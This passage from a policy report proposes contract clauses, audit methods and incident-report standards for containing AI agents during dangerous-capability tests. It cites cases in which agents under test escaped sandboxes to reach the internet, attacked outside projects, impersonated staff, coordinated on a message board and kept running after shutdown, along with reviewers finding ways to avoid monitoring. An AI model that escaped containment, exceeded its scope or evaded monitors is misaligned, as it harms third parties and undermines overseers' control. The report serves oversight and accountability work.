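A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Hurel and colleagues list "safe harbour provisions for good faith research" among the terms that developers and evaluators could put in a contract. Such a term could stop a developer from suing a researcher who finds a dangerous capability. It wouldn't affect the courier, because the courier didn't sign the contract.

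Only legislation could limit the courier's claim. A complete safe harbour would give operators a strong reason to follow the clauses and would assure a small evaluator that one accident couldn't ruin it. But it would also leave the courier with an $80,000 bill for somebody else's experiment, and would give operators little financial reason to deal with dangers they knew about but the clauses didn't cover.

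A better version would protect a compliant operator from fines and punitive damages but still make it pay the victim's reasonable costs. This need not be expensive. Suppose that following the clauses cuts the chance of a break-in during a large set of runs to 2%. With a loss of $80,000, the expected payment is $1,600, which an operator could insure against. (The 2% is invented, and a rare catastrophe would cost far more, so the law might also need a minimum level of insurance.)

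An operator should keep the protection only if it reports incidents within the deadlines. Negligence and strict liability both give operators a reason to hide incidents, and this condition would weaken it.

### Dividing the work by contract

Anthropic and Irregular each had reason to think that the other understood how their test would run. A contract can prevent such a misunderstanding by making both parties sign the same answer to each question. OpenAI's August 4 post provides a useful list of questions. In it, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies higher-risk evaluations and what it agrees with evaluators about scope, internet access, lowered safeguards, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notice. The post did not specify terms, so the division below is the draft's own.

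| Matter on OpenAI's list | Developer's task | Operator's task |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk tests | Disclose what the model has done in earlier tests, including any escapes | Set the level |
| Scope | Confirm that the prompt matches the agreement | Write the scope and give it to the agent |
| Internet access | Approve or refuse each request | Give a reason and propose the narrowest connection |
| Lowered safeguards | State exactly which ones are off | Ask only for what the test needs |
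| Isolation | Check some of the exit tests independently | Build the sandbox and run the tests |
| Credentials | Issue a key for the model that expires with the test | Keep the key outside the sandbox |
| Monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning | Watch commands and network traffic |
| Stop conditions | Cut off the model | Cut off the network |
| Notice | Report to regulators and help trace the cause | Tell victims, the developer and other customers |

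Either party should be able to stop the run without the other's agreement. If they disagree about the level of a test, the higher one should apply, because setting the level too high wastes time, while setting it too low can harm someone outside the evaluation.

Raftari also proposes that contracts forbid testing against real targets without explicit approval and require the parties to preserve evidence for a joint investigation. Irregular similarly suggests that companies agree, before an incident happens, on how to share model transcripts. Transcripts can contain a developer's secrets and a victim's data, so without an agreement, legal disputes over sharing them could delay an investigation by days.

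The contract must not give the developer control over the evaluator's findings. A developer needs to be able to refuse internet access on safety grounds, but it could use the same power to weaken an embarrassing test. Raftari proposes that developers supply information about the model and recommend controls, while evaluators keep authority over their conclusions. The evaluator could also publish any refusal along with the result.

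### The draft against three cases

Irregular's clearest breach is of the exits clause, since a check from inside the supposedly offline sandbox would have found the connection. Irregular would also have breached the names clause in the scenario with the real company's name, because it checked the name when it built the test but not before each run. Anthropic breached the scope clause because its prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. It also breached the abort clause in the January case because of its broken command.

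If the anonymous source is right that these tests normally had internet access, the open connection would have been deliberate. The outcome would be the same, because the companies would have run a level 3 test without writing down a reason for the connection, reviewing outgoing actions or monitoring the test adequately.

AISI wouldn't have breached the exits clause, since its connection was open on purpose, but it would have breached the scope clause. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI also had no live monitoring built for the evaluation, and a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible in some runs. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that internet access was "standard in our cyber testing". This suggests it would also have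 breached the review clause, because it had carried over a judgement it made about weaker models.

AISI might have missed the draft's 24-hour deadline for notice too. It detected the activity on July 28, and OpenAI says it heard about it on August 3. But the 24 hours would have started only when AISI found that an agent had gone out of scope, and the public record doesn't show when AISI traced two of the actions to OpenAI's model.

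OpenAI's case is the hardest for the draft. No clause requires an operator to know about undiscovered flaws, so the flaws in the package server weren't themselves a breach. OpenAI might even have met the exits clause on July 6, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed.

OpenAI would have failed to meet the draft duty on other grounds. The shared-services clause would have required OpenAI to record that every run could reach the package server and that the server could reach the internet. Under the draft, this access makes the evaluation a level 3 test, which requires review of outgoing messages and uploads. OpenAI had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, and in June its responders let the run continue after an alert. It also gave agents 198 tasks that none of its models had solved, without confirming that the tasks could be solved.

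The review clause matters most here. Both Raftari and the US agencies want operators to verify containment before restarting after an incident, and Raftari specifies that the fix must address the cause, not just the last exploit. OpenAI blocked the known flaw but resumed on July 7 with the same kind of server in the same position. An operator following the clause would have had to disconnect the server from the internet, or show why agents that had taken it over once couldn't do so again.

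### Objections

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a model, but most of the work required by the ten clauses can be automated or done earlier. If a check of the exits takes 20 seconds, 5,000 runs need about 28 hours of machine time, or 17 minutes with 100 sandboxes running in parallel. When someone builds a task, they can confirm that it is solvable. Monitoring is the most demanding clause, because keeping one person on duty for 72 hours takes nine eight-hour shifts. A small firm might struggle with that, but the developer's release schedule sets the deadline, and the developer can send the model sooner.

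Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, told Insurance Journal that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". The draft allows live connections at level 3, so it limits realism without ruling it out. If a precaution lowers a score, the evaluator can say so. OpenAI's playbook already recommends that reports describe the tools, budget and safeguards behind a result, and call a score a lower bound if the model could have done better with more resources. A developer that treats such a result as proof that the model is weak is misusing it, and opening the network isn't the only way to prevent that.

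The cost to small evaluators is a more serious problem. Hurel and colleagues warn that strict limits on access have already constrained independent research, and if only large companies could afford to meet the duty, developers would be left evaluating their own systems. Level 1 should cost very little, and Raftari would let a small team combine roles as long as each duty has a named owner. For levels 2 and 3, the developer could pay for the sandbox or lend one, and let the evaluator inspect it. Some small evaluators would still have to give up the most dangerous tests. That is a real loss, but damage to a third party's server is just as serious when the organisation responsible is small.

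Any list of precautions will also go out of date. The US agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how operators carry out their practices, and an exit test written in 2026 may miss a route that agents find in 2027. A statute could state the general duty and the purpose of each clause, and leave the technical details to a schedule that lapses after a year unless an expert body renews it. AISI aims to work with developers and others on best practice, so it could contribute to the schedule, though its own incident is a reason for others to help draft it. Raftari lists evidence that should prompt a revision, including agents routinely getting around scope files, abort commands that spoil valid measurements, and monitors that produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

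## How could an auditor check that the duty was met?

An operator could sign all ten clauses of the draft duty and still leave a sandbox connected to the internet. An auditor, an outsider who examines the evidence and reports a conclusion, could check that the operator has a policy, that someone configured the control it requires, that the control works when tested, or that it kept working throughout a run. An operator's claim to have "passed an audit" means little unless the operator specifies which of these the auditor confirmed.

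### Following one requirement through

Suppose a sandbox must have no route to the internet. The auditor can check the *policy* by reading the contract or test plan for that commitment. This takes an hour and shows only what the operator intended. Irregular's tests would probably have passed this check, since OpenAI describes them as "intended to be isolated from the internet".

To check *configuration*, an auditor needs a record of the network rules in force on the machine and when they took effect. The auditor should take this record from the running machine, because the sandbox may have loaded a different settings file from the one in the project folder. Irregular would have failed this check. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet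 Access* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

For the *test*, the auditor needs the dated results of the exit tests and the log of the outside server that should have received nothing. Ideally, the auditor would run the tests in person, at a time the operator didn't choose. But a pass shows only that the routes tried were closed at the time. OpenAI's rebuilt package server passed such a test in July, and agents were online again within two days.

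To check the whole run, the auditor needs a network log that covers every minute of it, kept on a machine the agent can't write to. An empty log could mean that no traffic left the sandbox or that the logging broke. To distinguish the two, the operator can have a program attempt a forbidden connection once an hour. The log should then show one blocked attempt per hour, and a missing entry reveals a gap.

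The agent's blocked attempts are useful evidence too. If a log shows 300 independent attempts of one kind and no successes, the true success rate for such attempts is probably below 1%. If the log shows no attempts, an auditor can conclude only that nothing tested the boundary. Few evaluations keep such a record. Of the 102 published agent-safety evaluations Bouke examined, only 23 distinguished, even partly, between attempts the environment blocked and attempts it let through.

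A sandbox's network log doesn't cover tools that run on the model provider's computers, such as web search, so the auditor also has to read some transcripts. A random sample is a poor way to look for rare breaches. If *k* transcripts contain a breach and the auditor reads a fraction *f* of them all, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Anthropic's July review found six such runs among 141,006. An auditor who read 300 transcripts at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts, or 39% of the total.

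A clean sample of 300 is therefore almost worthless as proof that no agent got out, though it can show whether the transcripts and the network log agree. An auditor would do better to have a program check the network log for every run, and to choose transcripts from runs where trouble is likely, such as very long runs, runs in which the agent failed its intended task, and runs with gaps in the log.

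### The AI Assurance Levels

The auditor's conclusion also depends on who supplied the evidence. A network log that looks complete proves less if the operator chose which runs to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit justifies. The paper was published in January, before the summer's incidents. Its levels are designed for audits of whole companies, and the last column of the table, which applies them to a sandbox, isn't part of the proposal.

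| Level | What the audit involves | What it could establish about "no route to the internet" |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses a particular system | The settings and test results that the operator supplied are consistent with a closed network |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the whole organisation | The auditor saw the settings and a test first-hand, and staff apply the same controls to other evaluations |
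| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted. Not yet feasible | The network stayed closed throughout the runs, according to records the auditor verified independently |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Not yet feasible | Nobody hid a relevant run or altered its records |

The levels measure how far an auditor can trust the evidence, not which of the four checks the auditor made. At AAL-1, an auditor could examine a log of an entire run but would have to take the operator's word that the log was complete.

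Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 seems too weak for tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open, so an auditor who relied on their statements would have repeated their mistake.

AAL-4 would be difficult even with a company that had nothing to hide. OpenAI was still finding copies of its research models running on July 29, more than a week after it began shutting them down, so it couldn't have given an auditor a complete list of runs in mid-July.

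### The Illinois audits

Of the four AI laws that apply to these developers, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit. From 2028, large developers must have their compliance audited every year, including whether they followed their own published frameworks. How much an auditor can check therefore depends largely on how the framework is worded, because an auditor can't identify breaches of a vague promise.

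The law places no duties on contractors like Irregular, so the audits would reach them only indirectly. If a developer's framework covers tests by outside firms, the auditor can ask the developer to show that those tests complied with it. The developer will have the evidence only if its contract entitles it to the contractor's settings and logs. If the framework doesn't cover outside tests, the auditor could have nothing to check.

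A yearly audit can also happen long after a test. An auditor who comes each January would be checking eleven-month-old records of a test run the previous February. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts, but a transcript can't replace a deleted network log. The operator should therefore keep configuration records and logs at least until the next audit is finished.

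### What outside reviewers have checked so far

No published review appears to have applied all four checks to a test sandbox. The closest is probably the exercise in which METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. Rein and Kaufman had access to OpenAI's code, internal documents, and the monitor's prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to know what share of the agents' work OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitoring. They found several ways to avoid the monitoring, and found that it didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began.

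No one could have learned any of this from OpenAI's monitoring policy. But the full findings are in a 61-page report that went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, while the public got a much shorter post in October. OpenAI was also changing the system during the review, so the findings describe an older version.

METR is also involved in most of the other reviews, including the Hugging Face investigation, METR's risk assessments at Anthropic, and the review that AISI promised of its July test.

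AISI and Anthropic have separately analysed why Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project during that test. Readers can compare the two accounts, although neither is independent, since AISI ran the test and Anthropic made the model. Both analyses concern the model's behaviour, so neither can show that AISI's new sandbox works. Test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected" (AISI, 2026).

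### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier AI companies agreed to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. They did so after a summer in which testing finished models had proved inadequate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, which testers can't see if they only have access to the model.

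AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators get the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. Companies could delay publication only for a limited time, to redact material such as trade secrets or security details. Evaluators could also speak directly to the board. That could have mattered in July, when the leaders responsible for OpenAI's response didn't know about the agents' message board.

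The first arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will study whether models try to subvert their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

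OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right about access. The visits are also too short, because an evaluator who leaves after six weeks can't tell whether a control worked for the rest of the year. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly. These assessments would also cover the security controls and permissions of a company's internal agents, which is much closer to an audit of a sandbox than Apollo's or Transluce's pilot.

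Even full access would only be a start, since an evaluator could have it and never open the network settings. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same point. Rein and Kaufman's access produced evidence because they used it to answer specific questions.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) turns this into a method. The developer states its safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify each one. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply it to monitoring, with claims that monitors cover every internal use of a model, would detect an agent that went rogue, and can themselves be trusted. They explicitly leave out sandboxes, but the same approach would work for "no agent under test can reach the internet":

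- *Coverage.* Every evaluation ran in a sandbox with the approved settings. One run on an unlisted machine falsifies this.
- *Capability.* An agent that tried to get out would fail. One successful exit test falsifies this.
- *Trust.* No agent could alter the tests or logs. One writable log falsifies this.

This kind of claim is much easier to disprove than to prove. An evaluator who finds no counterexample should therefore report how hard they looked, including how many runs they did, how many hours they spent and which routes they tried.

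### Incident reports that a reader can check

Most people will never see an operator's logs, so they have to judge the operator by what it publishes after something goes wrong. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says of Irregular's August account of its incidents, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." The account had no dates, no named owners for the fixes, and no criteria for verifying an improvement. It gave the number of incidents in words like "several" and "a handful".

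Woodward also shows that readers need to know the precise cause of a problem to tell whether a fix addresses it. Irregular suggested three explanations for giving its fictional company a real company's name: staff made a mistake, the real website was too obscure to find, or such websites can appear after a test is designed. Irregular proposed to keep rechecking its environments, but Woodward says this would directly fix only the last of these.

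The Record contrasts the post with AISI's report, which named the models and gave the number, nature and detection times of the incidents. An outsider could show that such a report was wrong, for example by producing an agent's message that AISI hadn't counted.

Bouke's audit of 22 incidents ends with a minimum list of contents for an incident report:

- whether the agent could have completed the task within its approved scope
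- whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it used it, distinguishing an agent that didn't try from one that tried and failed
- what kind of opening let it out, such as an open connection, an exposed password, excessive permissions, a public channel, or a target that shared its name with a real system
- how many agents took part and how they shared information
- when the event happened, when someone detected it and when the organisation disclosed it

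Almost any operator could supply these facts without revealing how an attack worked, yet only one of the 22 reports records whether the agent had a mechanism for stopping, and it does so because the mechanism failed. The list omits blocked attempts, which Bouke wants evaluations to record but doesn't ask for in incident reports, where readers need them just as much. It also omits what the operator will do about the incident, so a report needs to include Woodward's dates, owners and criteria as well. A statement such as "We have strengthened our checks" commits nobody to anything, but an outsider can test a promise that a named manager will publish the exit-test results every month from October.

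Sometimes the affected party has better evidence than the operator. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff. The events occurred during an outside alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs, and the agents accessed no private data. An auditor could compare the affected party's server log with the operator's network log. Any contact that appears only in the affected party's log would show that the operator's records are incomplete.

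### Secrets, money and shortages

Operators have good reasons to keep transcripts confidential, but confidentiality can give the audited company control over the findings. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, which METR disclosed at the top of the post. For its pilot, Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which at least lets readers give the results less weight.

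Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. An AI summary is a weaker safeguard if the model that reads the material comes from the company under audit, as it did in METR's Hugging Face investigation. Confidentiality is much less of a problem for the internet requirement, because an operator can publish most exit-test results without revealing anything from a transcript.

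Payment is harder to solve. Apollo Research takes money from organisations it evaluates, though it says the payment never depends on the outcome, and it excludes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter also rules out payment that depends on findings and points to the forum's own independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who, in the middle of an evaluation, is offered a job at four times his salary by the organisation he is evaluating. The evaluator also worries that he would lose future invitations if he wrote a critical report.

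The worry about invitations would remain even if somebody else paid the fee. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for anyone moving between the industry and an audit firm. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, like the body that oversees financial auditors in the US. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would address the problem most directly, but a voluntary pilot can't do that, because the company can end it.

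There are also few auditors to choose from. METR has a role in reviews of Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect all three. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo. They probably know the work better than anyone, but they also stand to gain from demand for it. The paper recommends accreditation and consortia to increase the supply of auditors. Dividing the work would help too. An experienced network-security tester can examine firewall rules and run exit tests without knowing much about language models, leaving the few AI specialists to read transcripts and judge whether a monitor would catch a capable agent.

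### When the settings change between runs

An engineer might add a server and reopen the connection the day after an auditor approves a sandbox. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. They would combine periodic deep audits with reviews after serious incidents and continuous automated checks for configuration changes.

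For a sandbox, the finding could list the model, its token budget, the software versions and a fingerprint of the network settings. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the settings files, and it changes if anyone edits them. Before each run, a program would compute the code again and compare it with the audited one. If they differ, the run doesn't start until the operator has repeated the exit tests and recorded who changed the settings. The codes would still match if someone discovered a new flaw in the software, so a published escape flaw should also suspend the finding until someone installs the fix.
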